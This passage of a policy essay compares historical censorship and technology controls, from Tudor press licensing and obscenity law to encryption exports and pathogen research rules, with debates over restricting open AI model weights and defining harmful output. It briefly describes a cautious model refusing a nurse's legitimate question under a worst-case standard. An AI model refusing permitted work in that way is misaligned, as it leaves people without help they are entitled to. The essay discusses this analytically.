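The philosopher John Locke, who had supplied many of these arguments, believed that people should be free to print whatever they might say and answer for it afterwards if they broke the law. But Free Speech History's *1695* agrees with Deazley that high prices and the Company's monopoly did more to end licensing.

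| Step | Who defined harm | Change from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1530: scripture in English | The king and his bishops | Starting point |
| 1538: all books in English | Mainly the Privy Council | More subjects |
| 1586 decree | Archbishop of Canterbury and Bishop of London | More people, an earlier stage (owning a press), heavier penalties |
| 1637 decree | Judges, ministers and bishops, by topic | Wider on all five measures |
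| 1641 collapse | No licenser | Narrower on all five measures |
| 1643 ordinance | Licensers appointed by Parliament | Wider again, close to 1637 |
| 1662 Act | Licensers, later with a royal Surveyor of the Press | Lighter penalties than in 1637; reprints exempt |
| 1695 lapse | Courts, after publication | Narrower, since printers needed no permission |

Harvey argues that the decrees of 1586 and 1637 were mainly trade regulation, and that historians have exaggerated how much they were meant to control content. If so, part of the widening shown in the table came from a guild extending its monopoly. The case would then be more relevant to the fear that large AI companies will use safety rules against competitors, but weaker evidence that censors' own idea of harm tends to grow.

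A rule requiring developers to get approval before publishing weights would resemble the 1662 Act quite closely, since both put the decision before publication. A company whose competitors needed approval would also have the same reason to support the rule as the Stationers did. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. The Stationers' Company could search London for presses, which are heavy and noisy, whereas anyone can copy weights silently at home. But very few organisations can train a leading model, so a government could police the original publishers of weights more easily than Elizabeth could police printers.

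### The Encyclopédie and open weights

Writers who oppose limits on open models often prefer the French example of the *Encyclopédie*, edited by Denis Diderot and Jean le Rond d'Alembert and published between 1751 and 1772. It tried to cover all human knowledge, including craft techniques that guilds kept secret. Merced (2026), in *When Gatekeepers Panic*, calls its illustrations of those crafts "an open weights release for the 18th-century economy".

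In 1752 the King's Council banned the first two volumes of the Encyclopédie after a religious scandal involving one of the contributors. The ban lasted three months, because Malesherbes, who oversaw the book trade, and Madame de Pompadour, the king's mistress, intervened. In 1759, with seven volumes out, Louis XV banned the whole work permanently, and the pope ordered Catholics to hand over their copies for burning or face excommunication. The second ban hardly worked in practice. It exempted the volumes of illustrations, so the publisher, André Le Breton, sold them openly. He printed the remaining text in secret under a false Swiss address, and officials mostly ignored it.

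At least four parties decided what was harmful, and they disagreed. The king and the pope condemned the Encyclopédie, Malesherbes tolerated it, and Le Breton, afraid of prosecution, secretly cut passages he thought too dangerous. Diderot found out years later. Users of an AI model similarly don't know what was removed when its developer filters the training data without disclosing it.

Merced's main argument is that the ban raised the price for a decade and a half and sent the profits abroad. Publishers in Switzerland issued cheaper editions, and about 25,000 sets were circulating in Europe by 1789. Merced expects limits on American open models to help Chinese developers in the same way, and recommends discounting warnings from companies that would profit from a restriction.

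That discount is reasonable, but a self-interested warning can still be true. The Stationers wanted their monopolies in 1586, but seditious books did exist. The *Encyclopédie* seems harmless partly because most modern readers approve of its ideas. Merced can't show that governments should leave AI models alone by citing a book banned in 1759, because the argument needs evidence about what those models can do.

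Merced concedes the largest difference between a book and an AI model. A reader must act on what a book says, while a model can itself run programs, send messages and move money. An article on glassmaking gives every reader the same words, and the reader still has to learn to blow glass. A model can adapt its instructions to one person's mistakes or do part of the job itself, as open models have begun to do in simulated break-ins to company networks. Howard, who also appeals to the Enlightenment, replies that models only calculate numbers until somebody connects them to a system that acts, so the law should address their use. But once the weights are public, regulators may be unable to find the person who makes that connection. For this reason, Merced accepts narrow controls for biology, finance and critical infrastructure, a position close to that of people who want limits only on severe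 dangers.

### Obscenity law: from Hicklin to Miller

Obscenity law is a good test of whether a vague definition of harm broadens over time. Britain's Obscene Publications Act of 1857 let magistrates order the destruction of obscene works but did not define obscenity. Lord Campbell, who proposed it, assured Parliament that it would apply only to works written for the sole purpose of corrupting the young.

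That assurance lasted eleven years. In *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), magistrates had ordered the destruction of an anti-Catholic pamphlet that quoted sexual questions priests might ask in confession. The seller, Henry Scott, wanted to discredit the Church rather than corrupt anyone, but Lord Chief Justice Cockburn held that his purpose didn't matter. The test was whether the material tended to "deprave and corrupt" people whose minds were open to such influence and who might come across it, and nobody had to show that it had harmed a reader. Works were therefore judged by how they might affect their most vulnerable likely readers, and courts that applied the test often judged isolated passages.

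In the United States, the Comstock Act of 1873 extended obscenity law to new subjects. It banned obscene material from the mail, along with contraceptives, abortion drugs and information about how to get them. It also raised the maximum sentence from one year in prison, set by an earlier postal law, to ten years with hard labour. Anthony Comstock, the anti-vice campaigner after whom the act was named, became a special agent of the Post Office and helped to enforce it. Congress had removed an exemption for doctors' prescriptions from the bill, and in 1876 a federal court convicted Edward Bliss Foote, a physician, of mailing contraceptive advice. Three years later, in *United States v. Bennett*, a federal court in New York adopted the Hicklin test.

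The reason for the law had changed. A ban on pornography doesn't obviously justify a ban on medical advice, but a ban on anything that encourages immorality can cover both, at least for people who believe, as Comstock did, that contraception encourages sex outside marriage. His definition of harm was broad from the start, so the case is weak evidence that officials' judgement drifted. It better illustrates what happens when a government gives a broad idea of harm to an enthusiastic enforcer.

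Obscenity law narrowed over decades, mainly through the courts. In 1930 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Mary Ware Dennett for mailing a sex-education pamphlet she first wrote for her sons. The judges in the case about James Joyce's *Ulysses* (1933, upheld in 1934) considered the whole book and its effect on a normal adult. In *United States v. One Package* (1936), an appeals court allowed doctors to import contraceptives for lawful medical use.

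The Supreme Court replaced Hicklin with a narrower definition of obscenity in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Material was now obscene if an average person, applying the community standards of the time, would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex. But the Court also held that the Constitution did not protect obscenity, and it upheld the conviction of Samuel Roth, a bookseller.

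*Miller v. California* (1973) set the test that American courts still use. A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

- an average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest;
- it shows sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way;
- as a whole, it lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

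Under Hicklin, a prosecutor could single out an explicit chapter on venereal disease in a medical textbook and argue that a schoolboy might find it. Roth would require the prosecutor to show that the whole textbook appealed mainly to prurient interest, which would be very difficult. Miller protects the textbook for its scientific value even if a jury finds the chapter offensive.

Miller still allowed more material to be banned than a test three justices had proposed in 1966, which would have protected any work that was not "utterly" without social value. Miller required serious value, which is harder for a defendant to show, and let jurors apply local standards. Justice William Brennan, who had written the Roth opinion, dissented in 1973. After sixteen years, he had concluded that nobody could define obscenity clearly enough to ban it for consenting adults.

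| Step | Who defined harm | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1857 | Magistrates | Starting point |
| Hicklin, 1868 | Senior judges | Lower threshold |
| Comstock Act, 1873 | Congress, postal agents and juries | More subjects and heavier penalties than earlier US law |
| Appeals courts, 1930–1936 | Federal judges | Higher threshold; doctors partly exempt |
| Roth, 1957 | Supreme Court, then juries | Higher threshold |
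| Act of Congress, 1971 | Congress | Fewer subjects, since contraception came off the list |
| Miller, 1973 | State legislatures and local juries | More exact subjects, but a lower threshold than the 1966 proposal |

A government can reach thousands of publishers through a site that hosts models, as it could through the Post Office. The Hicklin test resembles the approach of a cautious developer who trains a model to refuse any question that its worst imaginable user might abuse. The model can then refuse a nurse's question, much as the Comstock Act was used against a doctor.

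The later tests are hard to apply to a model because they depend on the dominant theme of a whole work, and model weights have no theme. Almost any general-purpose model would pass if a court considered everything it can produce, but would fail if one bad answer were enough to condemn it, which is roughly the standard Hicklin applied to books. A court could apply Miller to one story a model wrote, but that would not settle the legal status of the weights. An exact test is also easier to write for some dangers of AI than for obscenity, because examiners can check whether a model gives a working route to a nerve agent but cannot measure depravity.

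### British internet filtering and the Newzbin2 ruling

In 2004 the British internet provider BT built Cleanfeed, a system to block child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, decides which addresses Cleanfeed blocks. BT adopted the system voluntarily and knew that others might want to use it. McIntyre (2011) reports that in *Newzbin2* a BT director said the company would "simply cancel the project" if pressure to extend it became too great, and thought copyright owners were unlikely to sue BT.

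In 2010, the High Court ruled against Newzbin, a paid service that helped users find pirated films, but refused a blocking order. The service closed and reopened abroad as Newzbin2. Hollywood studios then sued BT for an order making it block Newzbin2 with the same methods that, according to Loeb & Loeb (2011), it already used for child abuse sites. Mr Justice Arnold granted the order in July 2011.

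McIntyre argues that Cleanfeed made the extension inevitable. A film industry representative said the studios had chosen BT partly because it already had the technology, and the judge noted that BT accepted that the block was feasible and did not call the cost excessive. This is an example of Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism. But "inevitable" is too strong, because Parliament had already given courts the power to make such orders in 2003, before Cleanfeed existed. The studios could have sued without Cleanfeed, though a provider with no blocking system would have had better arguments about cost and uncertainty.

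BT also warned that many more requests would follow. *NewzBin2* (2011), a note in a journal of intellectual property law, reports that Arnold thought this unlikely, because applications were expensive and copyright owners would concentrate on the worst sites. He also accepted that some users would get round the block, but thought it worth having even if it stopped only a minority of them.

Blocking did spread, with courts ordering providers to block the Pirate Bay in 2012 and sites streaming football in 2013. In 2014, in a case brought by the owners of Cartier and other luxury brands, the High Court extended blocking to sites selling counterfeit goods, which Bird & Bird describe as the first such order for trade marks. By 2018, according to *A Significant Win for ISPs*, a legal note, courts had ordered blocks on more than 500 websites. Arnold was right that each application took work, but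 not so much that it deterred rights holders from applying.

Birss (2015), in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v Sky UK Ltd*, records that internet providers stopped opposing blocking orders after the Newzbin2 rulings, and that judges decided most applications without a hearing. The courts still decided which sites were unlawful, but once they approved a block, the copyright owners could add new addresses for the same site, and the providers had no duty to check them.

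That 2015 case concerned Popcorn Time, a program that finds and plays pirated films. Earlier orders had covered sites that gave users a catalogue of films, but the Popcorn Time sites supplied a tool. The studios asked for a decision without a hearing, but Mr Justice Birss insisted on one because they had not properly addressed this difference. He then rejected two of their three legal arguments. He found that a site that merely offers the program does not communicate any film to the public. He granted the order on the third argument, that the program's suppliers shared a common plan with the sites hosting the films.

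Blocking had therefore widened on all five measures in eleven years. It covered new subjects, reached civil wrongs far less serious than child abuse, bound all the major providers, and applied to the supply of a tool as well as to content. Court orders that a provider could be punished for ignoring had also replaced a voluntary scheme. The orders that film and brand owners obtained all dealt with activity that was already unlawful, though the Newzbin2 order also blocked the roughly 30% of the site's content that was not film or television.

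Some attempts to extend blocking failed. In August 2011 the government dropped plans for separate blocking powers after the regulator Ofcom reported that users and site owners could evade every method. Under the existing orders, copyright owners had to return to court to add a different site. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the providers' appeal and made brand owners pay for the trade-mark blocks, which gave them a reason to request fewer.

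Popcorn Time is a closer comparison with open weights than any book, because it was free software that performed a task. A court could order a block on a site that distributes a model, and a filter built for one kind of forbidden file could be reused for another. But Birss stressed that Popcorn Time had no legitimate purpose and contrasted it with a twin-deck tape recorder, which people can use to copy anything. A general-purpose model is more like the tape recorder, though one fine-tuned only to make child abuse images is more like Popcorn Time.

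Blocking would also have less effect on a model that people have already downloaded, because the weights don't need to connect to outside websites. Popcorn Time relied on such websites for its films and updated catalogue, so the order could interfere with copies already on people's computers.

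## Historical cases: nuclear secrecy, cryptography and biology

Governments have also restricted technical knowledge because they feared what people might make with it, rather than what it might lead them to think. For this reason, American rules on nuclear weapons, encryption and dangerous germs resemble limits on model weights more closely than book bans do. Scientists wrote many of the rules in nuclear physics and biology themselves.

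### Nuclear secrecy and the hydrogen bomb article

American nuclear information is secret by default, whereas most official secrets are classified only after someone decides that a document needs protection. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes all the atomic information in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, as "born classified".

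The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept this principle in peacetime. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. The data stayed secret until the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would not harm "the common defense and security". Under this definition, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created restricted data without seeing a government file.

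Because this definition was already so broad, most later changes released information rather than restricting more of it. In November 1945 General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had asked the scientist R. C. Tolman to draft a declassification policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought there were probably good reasons to control information closely if war was likely within five or ten years. But they warned that such control "would weaken us disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

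Their tests for release included whether outsiders already knew the information or could easily work it out, which is close to the modern question of marginal risk. They also considered, but rejected, a rule of releasing anything that could not be kept secret. By the same reasoning, the fact that weights are easy to copy would not be enough to justify lifting a limit on them.

The army's reviewers released about 500 documents by the end of 1946. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 more and recommended releasing over 1,000. This high approval rate covers only the documents that reached a reviewer, so it is weak evidence of how much stayed secret.

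Quist notes that under the 1946 test, officials found it hard to conclude that a release would not help an adversary at all. Congress loosened the test in 1954. Officials now ask whether publication carries "undue risk", and *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires them to keep reviewing what they can release. The U.S. Code also lets them return some information to the restricted category after removing it. Restricted data has no expiry date, whereas most other classified documents become public after a set period unless officials exempt them.

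The best-known test of the law came in 1979. That February, *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to publish the technical passages while the case continued. This was a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Warren believed it was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

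Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. The magazine argued that its information was already public. The government answered that public facts could become secret when combined, and the physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article contained design ideas absent from the public literature. Warren agreed with Bethe and added that finding and combining the right facts had taken skill.

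Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly barred publication, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. This argument can justify much broader restrictions than the one Warren imposed. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people amounts to a thousand expected deaths, so someone who looks only at the size of the disaster could restrict almost anything connected with it. Warren also relied on other limits. Congress had passed a specific law, the government wanted only technical passages removed, and he saw no reason the public needed those passages to debate nuclear policy.

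The order failed because other people had the same information. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Parker (2009) recounts how physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper published that letter too. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979.

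The wording of the law had not changed, but officials had moved from guarding their own files to stopping a magazine from publishing an article, and then to classifying a list of things anyone could read. The last step is hard to defend on grounds of marginal risk. But the government lost its case against the magazine because the secret got out, and no higher court rejected Warren's reasoning. Unpublished model weights might stay secret for longer, since nobody could work them out from public sources and put them in a letter.

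### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, largely controlled American encryption policy, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes how the government classed cryptographic tools as munitions until 1996 and limited the length of the keys that companies could export. Computerwoche reports that the limit was 40 bits.

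A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The table is for a computer, or group of computers, that can test a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

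A 40-bit limit therefore let foreign customers keep messages from a nosy colleague, but not from an intelligence agency or any criminal or rival government with enough computing power. The protection weakened every year because computers became faster while the limit stayed the same. If computing speed doubled every two years, then after ten years the 56-bit search in the table would take less than a month.

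New America adds that the export limits also affected which tools Americans could get at home, presumably because companies wanted to avoid making separate versions for domestic and foreign customers.

In 1993 officials considered restricting encryption inside the United States. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes a proposal to President Clinton's national security team to put a government encryption chip in telephones and computers. The first version, a telephone chip called Clipper, used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the user's key so that investigators with legal permission can read the messages. The FBI also wanted to ban cryptography that did not meet the government's standard.

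Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, told the Senate in 1996 that voters sometimes elect very bad people, and that such a government could use this kind of technology to watch everyone who opposed it. His objection, like Volokh's, was that today's officials cannot control what later ones do. Zimmermann had been investigated for exporting 128-bit encryption but was never charged. New America reports that the evidence against key escrow was overwhelming by 1997, and the ban the FBI wanted never became law.

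The government then loosened the export limits in stages. Late in 1996 Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the department eased the rules for banks and for products with key recovery, another way of giving investigators access. In 1998 the administration relaxed control of 56-bit products generally. It also let companies send stronger ones to insurers and to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, and retreated from its demands for key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length, after a technical review, to most buyers outside countries it linked to terrorism. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000.

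### Bernstein's case and why the controls fell

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. He had written a paper about it, source code (the program text that programmers read and write) and instructions in plain English. According to Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, he asked the government whether he needed a licence to publish. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it in any form. Bernstein sued, because this meant that weapons export rules applied even to his academic paper.

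On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a lower court's ruling in his favour. The majority treated source code as speech. They found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials boundless discretion and guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor judicial review, according to LexPlug's brief of the case. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a commentary published that month, cautioned that there was "a huge 'if'" over whether the decision would last.

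The ruling lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing, and Cindy Cohn, one of Bernstein's lawyers, said in an Electronic Frontier Foundation statement that it was asking the court to rewrite the agency's regulations for it. On 30 September the full court agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the three judges' opinion. Before the rehearing, the administration announced more changes to the regulations, and in January 2000 it exempted publicly available source code, according to the online summary *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein got much of what he wanted, but the ruling was no longer binding. Whether its reasoning would protect model weights is a separate legal question.

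The administration may have relaxed the rules because of the courts. The exemption for source code answered Bernstein's complaint almost exactly, and the administration announced its broadest change four months after losing the appeal. But the administration had already eased the rules in 1996 and 1998, and the ruling concerned source code, so it helped companies that sold finished products less.

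Commercial pressure fits more of the sequence of events. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes lobbying by industry and privacy groups, and a bill to loosen the controls, which went through five congressional committees while the administration opposed it. Banks, insurers and American subsidiaries got strong encryption before most other foreign buyers, as one would expect if paying customers mattered. The final policy appears to have satisfied industry.

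Foreign supply strengthened the commercial argument. An American company loses a sale only if the customer can buy elsewhere, and in that case the limit no longer keeps strong encryption out of foreign hands. But foreign supply alone would not explain why officials favoured American subsidiaries, since other foreign buyers could have used the same suppliers. Commerce probably explains most of the relaxation and Bernstein's case explains the treatment of source code, though officials faced all three pressures at once and nobody can separate their effects cleanly.

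Supporters of open weights have similar advantages today. Many American companies support them, and Chinese developers would continue to publish if American ones stopped. The encryption case suggests that such advantages can reverse a restriction, but that reversal took years and left some controls in place.

### Asilomar and the gene-splicing rules

In February 1975 leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to assess the risks of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned many of the meeting's principles into rules. On the day the NIH issued the rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning all such research, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing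 Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. The first revision was slow, partly because the 1976 rules had no procedure for changing them, so a proposal to revise them could look like a proposal to break them. The struggle over the revision lasted until December 1978, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. NIH relaxed the rules much faster in the early 1980s.

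Of the historical cases, this is the clearest example of a restriction that was loosened because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. That was possible because the rules let research continue, so scientists kept producing evidence about safety. Under a total ban, like the one Cambridge considered, they would have produced much less. Letting some developers publish weights under conditions has the same advantage over banning publication entirely.

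The scientists who assessed the danger also wanted to do the research. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's legacy is a "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves, which can lead the public to acquiesce. The absence of disasters suggests that the scientists were right to relax these particular rules, but it doesn't show that experts with a stake in the outcome will usually be right.

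The rules may widen again. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, including natural germs that cause human disease, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread disease). The draft is also meant to reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work. According to a comparison from NIH (2026), the policy would add a requirement that institutions get NIH's approval for a written assurance of compliance every four years, but they would no longer have to send NIH annual lists of their safety committees' members.

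### The H5N1 papers

Late in 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tried to publish experiments in which they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study how influenza might spread among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

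American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. But NIH, which had funded the work, agreed with the advice, and the journals held the papers back. Early in 2012 flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in similar experiments, which lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

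The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that members thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that new evidence showed how knowing about particular mutations could help health officials watch for a dangerous strain. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins accepted the advice and said that the people who could use the information for public health must have it.

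Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported on a leaked letter that accused the process of bias. The board, however, explained that it had changed its estimate of the risks and benefits, not its idea of harm.

The day before the reversal, the government had introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins. Officials thus gave up a limit on publication while adding one on research. There was good reason to intervene earlier, because by the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference. An earlier review had also paid little attention to misuse. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes Robert Webster, a member of that review panel, as saying that it looked closely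 at laboratory safety but that the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface".

The Dutch government instead required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, which he applied for under protest and received in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch papers would need a licence in future. According to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, an Amsterdam appeals court annulled that ruling in June 2015 because Fouchier's employer, having received its licence, had no case to bring. As with Bernstein, the ruling no longer stands, and the courts did not settle whether a government can require an export licence for a scientific publication.

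### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, a kind of work known as gain-of-function research. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Separate rules for universities, also issued in 2014, did not mention gain-of-function research by name, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* pointed out.

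A policy published in 2024 combined the separate systems for reviewing misuse and pandemic risk, but it did not take effect on 6 May 2025 as planned. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. The replacement took more than fourteen months.

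The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The harm can be to health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and can include "an information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge itself.

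The new policy is much broader than the 2012 policy, under which a researcher could check whether a germ was one of the 15 on a list. The new policy, which describes itself as a "shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach", requires a researcher working on any germ to judge what the work might lead to and confirm the judgement in writing. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must also look for such research in their privately funded projects. Scientists who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose that money for up to five years.

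The policy does not ban purely computational work, including the design of new germs, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky papers but does not require it, and officials did not intend to impede publication, according to a summary from ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies. The funding ban does not stop entirely private work, though the government plans to explore rules for that too.

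Some of the criticism comes from people who wanted tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, cites both and reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

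Supporters of the policy argue that these experiments could cause a pandemic. That fear grew after Covid-19, though scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. The risk of a pandemic is a strong reason to restrict work on a highly contagious flu, but a much weaker reason to suspend tuberculosis projects. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology also objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The overly broad restrictions may be temporary if the review board lets the tuberculosis projects resume.

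Limits that apply only to federal money also create the pressure for equal treatment that Volokh describes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* makes this argument about a related policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and asks Congress to cover the buyers that the policy leaves out. Equal treatment would widen the rule in this case, but it might also improve safety, since someone planning an attack can buy DNA without a federal grant.

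### What the cases can and cannot be used to show

The table puts these cases beside the earlier ones on books, obscenity and websites.

| Case | Original aim | Who defined harm | What widened | What narrowed | Likely main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | Stop religious reformers' books | Crown and bishops, later Parliament's licensers | Fifteen books to almost all printing; heavier penalties | Collapse in 1641, final lapse in 1695 | Political fear and a guild's monopoly; later, anger at the monopoly |
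| *Encyclopédie* | Suppress irreligious writing | King's Council and the pope | Two volumes to the whole work | Officials mostly ignored the second ban | Religious scandal; later, sympathetic officials |
| Obscenity law | Stop works meant to corrupt the young | Magistrates, judges, Congress and juries | Works with other purposes; contraception | Tests of the whole work; contraception removed | Vague definition and a zealous enforcer; later, courts |
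| British website blocking | Block child abuse images | A charity, later courts | Piracy, counterfeit goods and software tools | Brand owners had to pay for blocks | Reusable technology and lawsuits |
| Nuclear secrecy | Protect bomb designs | Congress, officials and scientific reviewers | Use against a magazine and a list of public sources | Declassification; easier test for release in 1954 | Fear of proliferation; later, value to science and leaks |
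| Encryption exports | Keep strong encryption from foreigners | Security and export officials | An academic paper; a failed plan for domestic limits | Key limits eased from 1996 to 2000 | Commerce, with help from courts and foreign supply |
| Gene-splicing rules | Contain altered organisms | Scientists and NIH | 2026 draft covers all biohazards | Relaxed from the late 1970s | Feared dangers did not appear; later, a wish to modernise |
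| Pathogen research | Prevent misuse of flu research | Advisory board, then the White House and funding agencies | Fifteen agents to any agent; review to a funding ban | Both H5N1 papers published | New evidence; later, fear after Covid-19 |

Every case in the table has entries in both the widening and narrowing columns, which counts against the view that restrictions can only grow. But the table can't show how often restrictions grow, because people remember these cases for the fights they caused. Suppose governments imposed 100 restrictions, of which 20 widened a great deal and 80 hardly changed. If historians wrote about 10 of the 20 and 2 of the 80, readers would know of 12 cases and might conclude that restrictions widen 83% of the time, when the true figure was 20%.

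In biology, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats the H5N1 dispute as exceptional and examines why reviewers had flagged so little other research. The biosecurity board had proposed an oversight system in June 2007, and by late 2011 the government still had not officially responded. Few people would choose those four years as a historical example because little happened, and restrictions that officials quietly dropped are easy to miss for the same reason.

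The result also depends on when the count stops. Scoring the gene-splicing rules in 1985 would have shown a clear narrowing, but scoring them after the 2026 draft takes effect may show a widening. A fairer study would choose a set of restrictions, such as every rule one agency issued in a given year, before looking at what became of them, and then score each at fixed intervals.

Even an unbiased count of cases would give equal weight to unequal dangers. Wrongly blocking a website that sells counterfeit watches is a smaller mistake for a court than wrongly allowing a weapon to spread, and extending a rule to one more subject has different consequences in each case. The history of film piracy is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a government should be about a model that could help start a pandemic, and the history of the hydrogen bomb is a poor guide to whether a model should write crude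 jokes.

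## Written rules: who defines harmful content and how the lists have changed

AI developers, hosting sites and governments publish many of their rules on what models may produce, and they revise them often. Readers can compare versions to find even small additions and deletions. The published rules are good evidence of what these organizations meant to forbid, but weak evidence of what anyone enforces, especially for models that people run on their own computers.

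### Four definitions of harm

Several definitions of harm can apply to one model. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to refuse requests on a list of subjects that includes hate, self-harm and personal data, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for the model requires only that users comply with all applicable law. When the company decided whether to publish the weights, it considered how severe a harm the model could help cause and how much the model added to what other open models could already do.

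A developer can define harm by subject, by existing law, by severity or by marginal risk. These definitions can lead to different decisions about the same prompt, such as a question about how influenza spreads or a request for a sexual story about two adults.

| Definition | How influenza spreads | Sexual story about adults |
|---|---|---|
| By subject | Refuse if the list covers dangerous germs in general; answer if it covers only weapons | Refuse if the list covers explicit material |
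| By existing law | Answer | Usually answer in the United States; refuse in China, which bans pornography |
| By severity | Look closely, since the worst outcome is a pandemic | Answer |
| By marginal risk | Answer, since any textbook explains it | Answer, since such stories are easy to find |

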